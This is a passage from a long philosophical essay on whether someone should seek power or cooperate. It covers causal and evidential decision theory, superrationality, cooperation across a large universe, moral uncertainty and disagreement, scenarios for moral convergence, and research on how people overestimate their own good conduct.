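According to *causal decision theory*, you should count only what your choice brings about. You can't affect what the copy does, so the chance that he enlarges is a fixed number q. Enlarging is worth 70q + 45(1 − q) and taking is worth 75q + 50(1 − q). Taking is therefore worth 5 more whatever q is, so the causal theorist takes, even against a perfect copy. This is the standard argument for defecting, as MacIntosh explains in *Preference's Progress* (1991).

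*Evidential decision theory* also counts what your choice is evidence for. If the copy matches your choice with probability p, enlarging is worth 70p + 45(1 − p) and taking is worth 50p + 75(1 − p).

| Chance that the copy matches you | Enlarging | Taking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 80% | 65 | 55 |
| 100% | 70 | 50 |

With these payoffs, the evidential theorist enlarges whenever p is above 0.6. The answer to Christiano's question in this case is that the theorist should defect once X is so large that the copy is less than 60% likely to do as she does.

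Two players can often make the same choice without either's choice being evidence about the other's. If 90% of people take regardless, someone who takes will match the other side nine times in ten, but she would have faced the same 90% if she had enlarged. By enlarging she gives up 5, and she gains 25 if the other side enlarges too, so enlarging is worthwhile only if she expects the other side to be at least 20 percentage points more likely to enlarge when she does than when she takes.

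This argument for cooperating also works only if at least one side values a larger pie. Otherwise, taking is better for any p below 1, so a donor with strictly fussy values has little reason here for restraint, unless she wants to avoid the losses from the fight itself.

Philosophers disagree about which theory is right. They usually test the theories on Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed one. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 30% of philosophers would take both boxes, as causal theorists advise, and about 20% would take only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Experiments can't settle the dispute. If you enlarge and get 70 because your copy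 did the same, a causal theorist will say that your copy would have enlarged anyway and that you could have had 75.

Causal theorists also object that evidential reasoning gives bad advice in other cases. Caspar Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), discusses an example by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and likely to chew gum. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene, and from 11% to 8% among everyone else. But most people who chew have the gene, so deciding to chew looks like evidence of having it, and an evidential theorist might refuse gum that would help her.

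Oesterheld has two replies. First, the gene presumably works by making people crave gum, so someone who decides by studying the death rates learns little about her genes from her decision. Second, the link between gene and choice is different from the link between two copies, whose choices match because they reason the same way. Some decision theories count only the link between copies, so someone who follows them will chew the gum and also cooperate with her copy.

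### Deciding before the facts are in

Christiano adds a harder case, in which you see the confederate's choice before you make your own. If you know he has chosen to enlarge, you get 75 by taking and 70 by enlarging. Your choice is no longer evidence of his, so even evidential decision theorists will take. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who correctly tells every player in such a game what the others are about to do. Everyone then defects, and all of them end up worse off than if they had not been told.

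Real people behave a little like this. In experiments by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, players defected 97% of the time when they knew the other person had defected, 84% when they knew the other person had cooperated, and 63% when they didn't know. A causal theorist would defect in all three cases, and people who wanted to repay kindness should cooperate most when they know the other person has cooperated. We would expect the observed pattern if people treat their own choice as evidence of the other person's, although the usual explanation is that they are being irrational.

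*Updateless* reasoning avoids the harm done by such news. An updateless person follows the policy she would have chosen before she learned the facts. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). After the coin lands tails, paying only loses you $100, but an updateless person still pays.

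In the same way, a veil of ignorance could matter to a group that already knows its own strength. Suppose that one of two groups gains the power to take without retaliation, that each had an even chance of being that group, and that the weaker one can only enlarge. The stronger group knows that the other cannot repay it, but it can ask which policy it would have chosen beforehand, if the other group would have followed the same policy with probability p:

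- Sharing when strong: ½ × 70 + ½ × [70p + 45(1 − p)]
- Taking when strong: ½ × 75 + ½ × [45p + 70(1 − p)]

Sharing is the better policy when p is above 0.6, the same threshold as before. So updateless reasoning gives a group a reason to spare a weaker one only if it thinks the weaker group would probably have done the same in its place.

Someone has a fairly clear reason to become updateless about facts she has yet to learn, since she can expect to do better by committing in advance. That reason doesn't apply to facts she already knows. Oesterheld mentions other arguments that do, but considers them less straightforward and not well established. A party that already dominates its country can therefore resist the case for updatelessness more easily than a movement that hopes to control distant galaxies, because no movement yet knows whether it will control them.

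Causal theorists can accept part of this. Suppose one of them learns that someone will copy her tonight and make her play against the copies tomorrow. She should commit today to cooperating, by self-hypnosis if necessary, because this will cause the copies to cooperate too. But she has no such reason to cooperate with people whose ways of thinking are already formed, since nothing she does now can cause them to think differently.

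### Who counts as similar

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended the argument from copies to anyone who reasons well, and called the idea *superrationality*. In Oesterheld's version of his game, 20 people each send in a letter without consulting one another. Sending C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while sending D gives the sender $5. If everyone sends C, each player receives $38, and if everyone sends D, each receives $5. Hofstadter argued that rational people facing the same problem will reach the same answer, just as schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 all get 39. He concluded that each player should compare only $38 with $5, and send C.

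Cooperating can be worthwhile even if the players aren't perfectly alike. Sending C costs a player $5, and she gets $38 if all the others send it too, so it is worth doing if it makes each of them about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate. With more players, a smaller increase is enough.

When Hofstadter ran a similar game with 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected and six cooperated, and the cooperators he quotes had reasons other than his. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed that everyone thought as he did, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and inferred that about a third of the players would cooperate. But he then treated the others' choices as fixed, calculated that he would make about three times as much by defecting, and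 defected.

The two sides need to be alike only in how they decide in a prisoner's dilemma. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that your replica could have different hair or like different food. Gloor (2017), in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, similarly relies on the idea that two reasoners who follow the same procedure in very similar situations are unlikely to reach opposite conclusions. Their values can differ too. The donor would have no conflict with a copy that shared her values, so the argument matters only for people who reason as she does but want something else. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, for example, humans face a machine that cares about paperclips and is indifferent to human deaths. Both sides would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

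The reasons behind a choice matter more. Oesterheld observes that if you cooperate because of superrationality, your choice is no evidence of what people who dismiss superrationality will do. Similarly, if a player called Dennis adopts the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", his choice isn't evidence that the others will cooperate, because they don't share his reason for the rule. If anything, it is evidence that each of them is making an exception for themselves. A movement that urges restraint on everyone except people with what it considers the correct values has the same problem.

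By this test, political rivals are probably not very similar. Two parties often behave alike, but much of that comes from watching each other, or from having the same electoral rules and reading the same polls. These shared conditions work like the gene in the gum example, because a party that already knows about them learns little more about its rival from its own decision. Suppose one rival in ten would reason as the donor does and the other nine would take regardless. Even if her decision always matched that of the first kind, her restraint would make a randomly chosen rival only 10 percentage points more likely to hold back, half of what the two-group game requires.

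Oesterheld thinks that superrationality rarely matters on Earth. There are too few people for weak links between their decisions to add up, and if such reasoning were very useful here, he would expect people to have evolved a stronger tendency to use it. Most human interactions are also repeated, so people can rely on ordinary rewards and punishments. Forethought makes a similar point about the United States and China: each would probably notice if the other sped up its AI development, and could respond. Others are less dismissive. The philosopher John Leslie suspects that people vote partly because they ask what would happen if everyone in their party stayed in bed. Christiano says he would often cooperate "without a realistic hope of reciprocation", and that the reasoning may apply even more strongly to groups than to individuals.

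### The strong and the weak

Superrational cooperation can work even when the people you help cannot help you back. In another of Oesterheld's games, a long line of players can each keep $2 or give $5 to the next player. Nobody can repay the player behind them, so tit for tat is useless. But if nobody knows their own place in line and all reason alike, a player who gives has evidence that the player behind her gives too, and can expect $5 instead of $2.

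The arrangement may collapse if the players learn their positions in the line. The first player has nobody behind her, so she keeps her $2. The second can predict this, so he keeps his, and so on down the line, much as Alexander's hundred ranked men refuse to ban cruelty. Updateless players would still give, because they would have chosen that policy before they knew their positions.

Oesterheld uses the same structure to describe a civilisation that meets a far weaker one, and whose advisers want to destroy the weaker one for its resources. If civilisations hide from each other, the stronger one can't be sure that it is the strongest of all. By sparing its neighbour, it gains evidence that others will spare it. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest wouldn't have this reason to spare its neighbour unless it was updateless.

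Helping someone who would never reason superrationally is no evidence that anyone will help you, so a superrational group loses nothing by leaving out young children, animals and people convinced of causal decision theory. Oesterheld accepts this and concludes that superrationality cannot replace morality, since he and most other people care about such beings for their own sake. Digital workers who reason well might gain some protection, but animals would gain it only indirectly, from cooperators who care about them.

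### Distant reasoners in a large universe

Oesterheld's main claim is that superrationality becomes important once we consider the whole universe, which probably extends far beyond what we can observe and may be infinite. Some of its inhabitants presumably think about such dilemmas much as we do.

He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it by one more unit, or use the same resources to create a happy society full of art and science, which people elsewhere with other values would rate at 100. Far away, an art lover lives in a fascinating world where many beings suffer, and could relieve their suffering using few resources. The two will never meet or learn of each other. But if they reason alike, each one's generosity is evidence of the other's, and both can expect to gain.

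Even very weak links between our choices and those of distant agents can matter, because there are so many such agents. If 99.99% of them have no link with us, a billion linked ones may still be left. If our cooperation makes each of those 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. So if the donor takes a larger slice from her rivals here, that is evidence that similar reasoners with other values are doing the same where they are strong, and some of them will be taking it from people who share her values.

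The argument applies only if she cares what happens in places she can never reach, so it gives someone who cares only about her own country no reason to cooperate. She also needs some idea of what distant agents want and a way to provide it without giving up much. If the universe is infinite, value also can't be summed in the ordinary way, though Oesterheld expects a solution to preserve most of his conclusions.

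Causal theorists reject the full argument, but he thinks a weaker version may apply to them. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches that contain near-copies of each person. A causal theorist who commits herself today can affect all the copies that will split off later, so she has a reason to commit to cooperating with them. She might also have some doubt about causal decision theory, and the researcher Johannes Treutlein argues that in a large enough universe even a little doubt is decisive, because so much more is at stake if the rival theories are right. For example, with a million times as much at stake, a 1% credence in evidential reasoning would outweigh a 99% credence in causal reasoning by about ten thousand to one. But weighing theories this way tends to favor whichever one has the highest stakes, however unlikely it is,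 and many people would see that as a reason not to weigh them this way.

People who accept the argument are cautious about its strength. Oesterheld calls it an extraordinary claim with strong implications for how to do the most good, and says that much more research is necessary. *Considerations for growing the pie* adds that we might be living in a simulation run by the beings whose choices resemble ours. It is unsure how strong the consideration is overall, but says it "might be very strong". The subject is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on it from as recently as 2025, but states that the subject is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

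### Serving a compromise among many values

Agents who can't communicate still need to know what to aim for. Oesterheld proposes that they all adopt the same *compromise utility function*, a weighted sum of what each of them wants:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here u₁ scores outcomes by the first agent's values and λ₁ is the weight those values receive. Harsanyi proved that the compromise must be a weighted sum if it and every agent rank gambles by expected utility, and if it rates one gamble at least as highly as another whenever every agent does. An agent who adopts the compromise will serve whichever values gain most, after weighting, from what she can do, even if they aren't her own.

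The theorem doesn't provide the weights. An agent who gives her own values extra weight has evidence that others are doing the same, and they all miss some of the gains from cooperation. But if a compromise gave equal weight to the values of a millionaire and a beggar, the millionaire would spend half her fortune on his aims and get little back, so she has no reason to join. Oesterheld leaves the exact formula open but prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain, perhaps adjusted for the resources each contributes. That adjustment would let the strong keep much of their advantage, as they do in a Nash bargain.

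He also thinks agents should settle the weights before they learn whom the compromise will favour. Suppose Ann likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla and Ben likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow a machine will make only one of the flavours, each equally likely. Ann and Ben can each take one cake for themselves or send 1.2 cakes to the other. If a cake of the less preferred flavour is worth 1, each can expect 1.5 by always taking a cake. If they agree instead that all the cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour, that person gets 2.2 cakes worth 4.4, so each can expect 2.2. If the machine then makes vanilla, Ann gets nothing from the agreement and would like to change the weights. If she is updateless, she still sends Ben the 1.2 cakes.

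Oesterheld argues that uncertainty about what distant agents value doesn't justify the donor in serving only her own values, even if those are the only ones she is sure of. She doesn't know how common her own values are either. People on Earth already hold very different values, and she has no reason to assume that hers are more widespread in the universe than her neighbours'. Until more is known about what distant agents value, he recommends work that is useful on many views, such as promoting cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also wants future AI systems to reason well about decision theory, because they may be much better than people at working out what distant agents want.

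Someone who accepted all this might still want power to serve the compromise rather than her own preferences. *Considerations for growing the pie* tentatively concludes that this motive would remove the decision-theoretic objection to seeking power but do little about the practical one, since her opponents would have only her word about how she intended to use that power.

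## Moral error, disagreement and the chance of agreement

All the reasons for cooperating so far have taken the donor's values as fixed and concerned how she can best serve them. But she could be wrong about what is good. Educated people once defended slavery at length, and her own convictions could contain an equally serious mistake. If her side wins control of the distant future and her values are mistaken, the mistake could last for millions of years.

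### How doubt changes the value of control

Suppose resources produce value only when their owners act on the correct moral view. MacAskill suggests that someone who doubts there are moral facts can read "correct" as "what I would want after an ideal process of reflection". A donor controls 1% of all resources. She gives herself a 30% chance of acting on the correct view when it matters, and gives everyone else 20% on average. If she takes another ten percentage points of the world's resources, the expected value of the future rises by only one percentage point of its maximum, because she is only ten percentage points more likely than the previous owners to use them well.

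She could achieve almost as much by helping other people think better. If better public debate raised their chance from 20% to 21%, the gain across the 99% of resources they hold would be 0.99 percentage points. Her doubt weakens the case for taking resources mainly because it narrows the gap between her chance and theirs. If she still had a 30% chance but thought that nobody else had any, taking the same resources would add three percentage points.

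Someone who seeks power might plan to gain it first and reflect afterwards, but she might not act on her conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger, but you would probably still buy the present. They also point out that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. In a podcast interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill said that any single actor probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflecting.

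Someone who is unsure between moral views can also hedge. Suppose the donor mostly believes that value grows in proportion to resources, but thinks it possible that one flourishing galaxy is about as good as things can get. If she left the Milky Way to people with the second view, she would give up less than a ten-billionth of the roughly 10^22 stars within reach. Forethought recommends such concessions to easily satisfied views. Their worth depends on how she compares a view on which value has an upper limit with one on which it has none. There is no agreed method for making that comparison, but she would give up so little that she may not need one.

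### When careful people disagree

The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has much reason to assume that the other made the mistake. Adam Elga defends the *equal-weight view*, according to which you should give the judgement of an *epistemic peer* as much weight as your own. A peer is someone as well informed as you are and as likely to judge the question correctly.

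Suppose the donor and a colleague disagree about a question with two possible answers, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Once she learns that they disagree, she has a 50% chance of being right. If she is right 90% of the time and he is right 80%, her chance is 69%. If three such colleagues all disagree with her, it falls to 12%. But if all three repeat what one teacher told them, they count as one person, and her chance goes back to 69%.

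Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view neglects the original evidence. Suppose the evidence justifies 20% confidence in some claim. One person reads it correctly, while an equally able colleague misreads it and is 80% confident. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, even though one of them made no mistake. Kelly thinks a peer's opinion should be added to the original evidence, not replace it. A defender can reply that the person who read the evidence correctly may have no way to know that she did. Another objection is that philosophers disagree about the equal-weight view itself, so the view may require its own supporters to be less confident in it.

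Peers are especially hard to identify in ethics, because nobody has a record of past answers that both sides accept. Elga imagines two friends from opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. Each also thinks the other is wrong about many related questions, so neither has to regard the other as a peer. This conclusion seems too convenient, because it lets people dismiss those who disagree with them most.

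It also leaves the donor in an odd position where she may be able to discount her opponents, but has to take her allies seriously when they differ from her, because they agree with her about nearly everything else. If her values are fussy, even a small difference could lose most of the value. *Considerations for growing the pie* similarly advises people to think of empowering their friends as empowering altruistic peers who may keep disagreeing about important things.

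### Giving weight to what others want

Even if the donor were sure of her values, she might care whether other people get what they would want after reflection. *Considerations for growing the pie* quotes Christiano, who is "strongly inclined" to give their wishes some weight.

A small weight can make a large difference to someone who controls little. A weight of one-tenth means that the donor values ten galaxies used as others want as much as one galaxy used as she wants. Suppose she has 1% of all resources and can either help everyone's resources grow by 1% or raise her own share from 1% to 1.1%. The table shows what each option is worth to her, as a percentage of the value she places on controlling everything.

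| Weight on others' considered values | Everyone's resources grow by 1% | Her share rises to 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| One-tenth | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Equal to her own | 1.00 | 0 |

If she gives others no weight, taking control is ten times better. Giving them a weight of about one-twelfth is enough to reverse this, because they control 99 times as much as she does. Earlier, when she gave others no weight, she valued an extra quarter of a percentage point of control as much as ending all extinction risk. With a weight of one-tenth, she would need about three extra percentage points to value the two equally.

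This kind of concern differs from the strategic kindness that Tomasik recommends in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). He argues that even if you don't care at all about other groups' values, you should help them when it requires little sacrifice, unless they prove uncooperative. Someone who cares directly about other people's aims still wants to help those who can't return the favour, but someone who follows only Tomasik's advice has less reason to.

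This concern might not survive reflection. Some readers told MacAskill and Moorhouse that they expected to keep an intrinsic preference for other people getting what they want, especially people like them. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that after enough reflection, both the readers and those people may be extraordinarily different from who they are now. They compare the readers to a six-year-old who is certain that a classmate will be their best friend forever. The donor would also have to decide whether to give cruel aims any weight. If she valued her own judgement nonillions of times as much as anyone else's, as Tyler John thought he might, the weight she gave other people's aims would be too small to matter.

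### Three scenarios for moral agreement

Someone who expects others to go on disagreeing with her may conclude that only personal power can produce the future she wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer this in section 5 of *Convergence and Compromise*. The essay distinguishes three scenarios by who would converge on accurate moral views in "good conditions", where nothing, such as an early lock-in, prevents people from producing a mostly-great future if they want one:

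- **No convergence:** even in good conditions, beings of any kind with different preferences almost never converge.
- **Human convergence:** in good conditions, humans generally converge with each other, while aliens and AIs generally don't converge with humans.
- **Broad convergence:** in good conditions, at least a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs would converge with each other.

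The second scenario has variants in which the people who converge are compatriots, followers of one religion or people who share a moral outlook.

Many people believe in human convergence, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it less plausible than the other two. If only a very specific kind of future is close to the best, the preferences humans share are too vague to lead them all to it. Something about the world would have to lead people towards the same view, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, or a feature of good experiences that makes whoever has them believe they are good. But that might lead aliens and AIs towards the same view too.

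### What a hundredfold gain in power is worth

Their first argument compares what one person can achieve in the scenarios with no convergence and broad convergence. With no convergence, suppose she has one billionth of all power. The future is on track for one hundred-millionth of the value she could achieve with total power. This is ten times her share of power, because she might influence the most important decisions or gain through moral trade. Over her lifetime, she multiplies her power a hundredfold, and the value rises in proportion:

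1/1,000,000 − 1/100,000,000 = 0.00000099

By her standards, the future is a hundred times better but still has only about a millionth of the value it could have had.

Suppose that, with broad convergence, there is an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future reaches 10% of its potential. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible value. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.001% adds one millionth of the best feasible value. Raising the quality of a surviving future from 10% to 10.0001% of its potential adds 0.8 millionths. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that someone who devotes her life to either goal could do better than this, and so achieve more than the power-seeker.

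They offer this as a judgement, without calculating what one life's work could do. One way to assess it is to ask how many careers it would take to double the quality of the future, from 10% to 20% of its potential. If it took about 80,000 people contributing equally, each would match the power-seeker's gain. If it took 1,000, each would achieve about 80 times as much. Nobody knows which figure is closer, but few people work on the problem now, and the first to do so may achieve more than the average.

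The donor also doesn't know which scenario she is in. Suppose that human convergence is impossible, that seeking power helps only if there is no convergence, and that cooperative work to improve the future's quality helps only if there is broad convergence. The table shows how likely broad convergence has to be for the cooperative work to be better.

| Quality of a surviving future rises from 10% to | Chance of broad convergence needed |
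|---|---|
| 10.0001% | 55% |
| 10.001% | 11% |
| 10.01% | 1.2% |

### Caring more about worlds with convergence

In his first argument, MacAskill treats complete success as equally valuable in each scenario and compares how much of it one person can secure. His second argument, which he and Moorhouse call much more debatable, is that complete success may matter more to him if there is broad convergence. He thinks he is much more likely in that scenario to have strong preferences about the whole cosmos after reflection. If there is no convergence, he expects his preferences to be closer to today's common sense, and therefore much less to be at stake.

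If he cares ten times as much about a world with broad convergence, the 11% in the table falls to 1.2%. But this argument depends on his psychology. John expects to care enormously about how the universe is used even if nobody comes to share his tastes, so he has no reason to discount worlds without convergence. Someone devoted to preserving her own tradition might care most about worlds in which nobody else would preserve it. She could reject MacAskill's second argument without rejecting the first, but the first also relies on a choice about how to compare stakes, because it counts complete success equally in both scenarios.

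### When convergence is unlikely or power is large

The first argument fails if the chance of broad convergence is low enough. If that chance were John's 2.4 in a million, cooperative work would have to add about two-fifths of the best feasible value to match the power-seeker's one part in a million, which no single career could do.

If people with different preferences almost never converge, that helps John's case for seeking power himself more than it helps the donor's plan to back her allies. Her allies probably won't converge with her either. They may agree with her about the next election and still want very different things done with distant galaxies. She would have to seek power for herself, and even then her future self might not want what she wants now.

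The argument also depends on the person starting with little power, as MacAskill and Moorhouse admit in a footnote. Someone who began with a billionth of all power and ended with a thousandth would gain about 0.1% of the possible value. To match that, cooperative work would have to raise the quality of a surviving future from 10% to about 10.125%. If a ruler or the head of a leading AI company could go from 1% of all power to 10%, and value rose in proportion, the gain would be nine percentage points. That is more than the future's entire expected value with broad convergence, which is 8%. To match it through cooperation, they would have to raise the quality of a surviving future from 10% to 21%. Powerful people can also do more good by cooperating, for instance by negotiating a treaty on who may own other stars, but this argument gives them a much weaker reason for restraint than it gives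 an ordinary citizen.

If only humans converge, the donor gains little by taking power from other people, since they would come to share her views anyway. She gains far more by preventing AIs with other aims from taking control of the future from humans. This too is a struggle for power, but most people would be on her side. Variants of this scenario are more divisive. For example, if only followers of her own religion would converge on the truth, she would have a strong reason to want them in charge.

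The scenarios also affect the value of survival. Elsewhere in the series, MacAskill estimates that if humans went extinct but most other mammals did not, there is a better than even chance that another species would rebuild civilisation. If no intelligent life returned to Earth, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. If these replacements would do as well as humans, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears. Assuming they would do as well is natural if aliens would converge with us. To add one part in a million, the donor would then need to raise the chance of survival by one in 25,000, four times as much as before. Work on the quality of the future is a better test of the argument because it doesn't need this correction.

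### Would moral facts bring people together?

The chance of broad convergence depends partly on whether *moral realism* is true, the view that there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny this. MacAskill has been surprised by how many people, including some with quite anti-realist views, think that even a single ruler of the world would have a good chance of producing a near-best future. He and Moorhouse doubt that, whether or not realism is true.

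If there are moral facts, careful people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the truth may be strange and demanding. Philosophers called internalists think that a sincere moral belief always brings some motivation to act on it. If they are right, people may avoid learning the truth, the way they avoid lectures about how much they ought to give to charity. Externalists think that people can hold a moral belief without being moved by it, so everyone might agree about what is right and still not do it.

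If there are no moral facts, people act on what they want, or would want after reflection, and it is hard to see why they would all end up wanting the same thing. Even two people who think only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. The philosopher Derek Parfit observed that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and reading a tragedy have no distinctive quality in common. Anti-realists could try to agree on whatever experiences most attract the beings who have them, but people also value hard exercise and sad films. People may also reflect differently, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions that conflict with a simple theory.

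Forethought models reflection as a random walk. Two people start with the same view, and each keeps taking small steps in random directions. The expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. Their initial agreement is therefore little evidence that they will agree after long reflection. But the model assumes that nothing pulls people back towards the same view, and it doesn't show that this assumption is true. If good arguments pull people together strongly enough, the distance stops growing.

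Agreement today is weak evidence about whether people will agree in the future. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any aim, and people may agree less once technology lets each group pursue its final aims directly. People also conform under pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president reported a divine revelation, but the US government had also been pressing it to do so. The World Values Survey finds that as countries grow richer, they tend to become more secular and to value self-expression more. But Jackson and Medvedev found that the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world on questions such as divorce and homosexuality widened over 40 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite this finding but say they have not vetted it.

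Past moral progress often came from wronged groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds couldn't either if companies had trained them not to ask for rights.

Someone certain of anti-realism should therefore think broad convergence very unlikely, and MacAskill's first argument gives her little reason not to seek power. But few people can be that certain. Suppose the donor thinks realism has a 20% chance of being true, and that broad convergence has a 25% chance if realism is true and no chance otherwise. Broad convergence then has a 5% chance overall. On the assumptions behind the table, cooperative work is better if she can raise the quality of a surviving future from 10% to more than about 10.0024%.

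Realism doesn't help her much either if people don't converge on the correct view. Power would then be useful only if she were one of the few who act on it. If she had a 1% chance of reaching the correct view and acting on it, her hundredfold gain in power would be worth about one part in a hundred million of the best feasible value.

### Keeping many moral views in power

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more realistic to hope that some people converge and get much of what they want by trading with everyone else. They consider cases in which as few as one person in a million converges, which would be about 8,000 people today. Nobody can reliably identify these people in advance, so MacAskill wants people with many different moral views, and many ways of reflecting on them, to keep some power.

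Suppose that 1% of people would reach the correct view and act on it. Ten rulers chosen at random have about a 10% chance of including at least one of these people, while 500 have more than a 99% chance. But including them may not make the larger group better, because if value is proportional to resources, a guaranteed 1% share is worth no more than a 1% chance of everything. A society with many views does better because its members can still trade with and persuade each other. If people with the correct view persuaded a tenth of everyone else, their share would rise from 1% to 10.9%. Such a society also does better if the correct view is easily satisfied, because a 1% share of resources may then be enough.

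MacAskill calls a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, a *viatopia*. He thinks such a society would probably face little risk of catastrophe, keep many options open and make major decisions through careful reflection. In the interview with Wiblin, he compared this approach to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process of deliberation that allowed for experiments rather than a particular outcome. People may find it easier to agree on such a process now, before anyone knows what they would want after long reflection.

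Keeping many views in power is also risky, because some groups may use their share of power to threaten others. And it helps minorities little if a majority can outlaw what they value. MacAskill notes that most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might see this as a ban on the best goods that money can buy. Similarly, a future majority might ban a kind of experience or a kind of mind that would have contained most of the value of the best futures.

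For example, suppose 99 people each mildly dislike some activity, and a ban is worth 1 unit to each of them. For one other person, the activity is worth 1,000 units. A ban passes by 99 votes to one, although the majority gains only 99 units and the other person loses 1,000. Majority rule works better when people vote on what they think is right and are usually correct. If 1,001 people each have an independent 51% chance of judging a question correctly, the majority is right about 74% of the time. If each has a 49% chance, that falls to about 26%. This is a serious problem if the correct moral view is as strange as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. People may also vote to show loyalty to their group, without thinking much about the question.

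Digital minds could make majorities even less reliable as a guide. MacAskill expects that if they had the same political rights as humans, they would soon hold almost all the votes because there would be so many of them. If their creators had chosen their values, those values could prevail in every election. But if digital minds couldn't vote, humans could outlaw whatever digital minds value most.

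Constitutional rights could protect minorities from some of these bans, and groups with different values could govern separate star systems. But a group left entirely alone could fill its own systems with suffering. MacAskill says he has no good answer to several questions about space, including whether owners should be free to create beings that suffer egregiously.

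## Who gains power and how power changes them

The donor earlier calculated that she had a 30% chance of acting on the correct moral view when it matters, against 20% for everyone else. She assumed that she would keep this advantage after gaining power. MacAskill's third reason for wariness is that power may change her so that she loses it.

Suppose one of the donor's political allies promises to share control with the parties he defeats, then wins and shares nothing. He may have misjudged himself from the start, or he may have been ruthless all along and beaten kinder rivals because of it. Holding office may have changed him, or he may be the same man who broke his promise because his incentives changed. The explanation matters when the donor picks her next candidate. Friends who know a candidate well can correct his flattering view of himself, but their advice is much less useful if office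 changes nearly everyone.

### Predicting one's own conduct

Most people think they are more likely than their peers to act generously. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, investigated whether people are too cynical about others or too kind to themselves. Participants predicted what they would do in a given situation and what their peers would do, and the researchers compared both predictions with what people actually did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, reports three of the results:

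| Action | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for peers | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |

Participants overestimated themselves by 23 to 40 percentage points, but overestimated other people by at most 13. Epley and Dunning think this is partly because people consider how others usually behave when predicting someone else's conduct, but not when predicting their own.

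Peers who knew only five facts about a student's attitude to the election predicted whether that student would vote almost as well as the student did. The correlation between predictions and actual voting was 0.48 for the peers and 0.51 for the students, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

People also underestimate how much their circumstances will affect them. In another study that Dunning describes, students imagined seeing a research assistant spill a box of jigsaw pieces. They thought they would be about 90% likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected the share of other students who helped to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, the share who helped fell from 50% to 23%. The students understood that being in a group makes people less likely to help, but did not think this applied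 to them. Someone who thinks power corrupts other people could make the same mistake about themselves.

This mistake can lead people to refuse safeguards. Participants in a budgeting study thought a service that offered tips and monitored their spending would make almost no difference to them. When researchers assigned people to it at random, it made them about 11% more likely to meet their goals. The donor might likewise support term limits for politicians in general but see no need for them in her own case.

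Most of these acts were minor, and many of the participants were American students. The pattern also isn't universal. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave away about as many sweets as they had predicted, while children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away far fewer than predicted. But larger temptations don't seem to make people's predictions more accurate. In *What we say and what we do*, participants chose between keeping money and sparing another person pain. They kept more when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical, though 74% of people in a survey expected them to keep less.

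Dunning recommends that people predict their own behaviour by asking what others would do in their place. If the donor follows this advice, her estimate for herself may fall from 30% to the 20% she assigns to everyone else. Taking another tenth of the world's resources would then add nothing to the expected value of the future.

### From intention to action

The donor could reply that she firmly intends to share power, which is more than a forecast. Psychologists have studied how often people carry out their intentions, mostly intentions to exercise, eat well or get vaccinated. *Beyond the cross‐section* distinguishes two main ways to study the gap between intention and behaviour. One measures how much of the variation in people's behaviour their intentions explain, and the other looks at whether people who intend to act do so.

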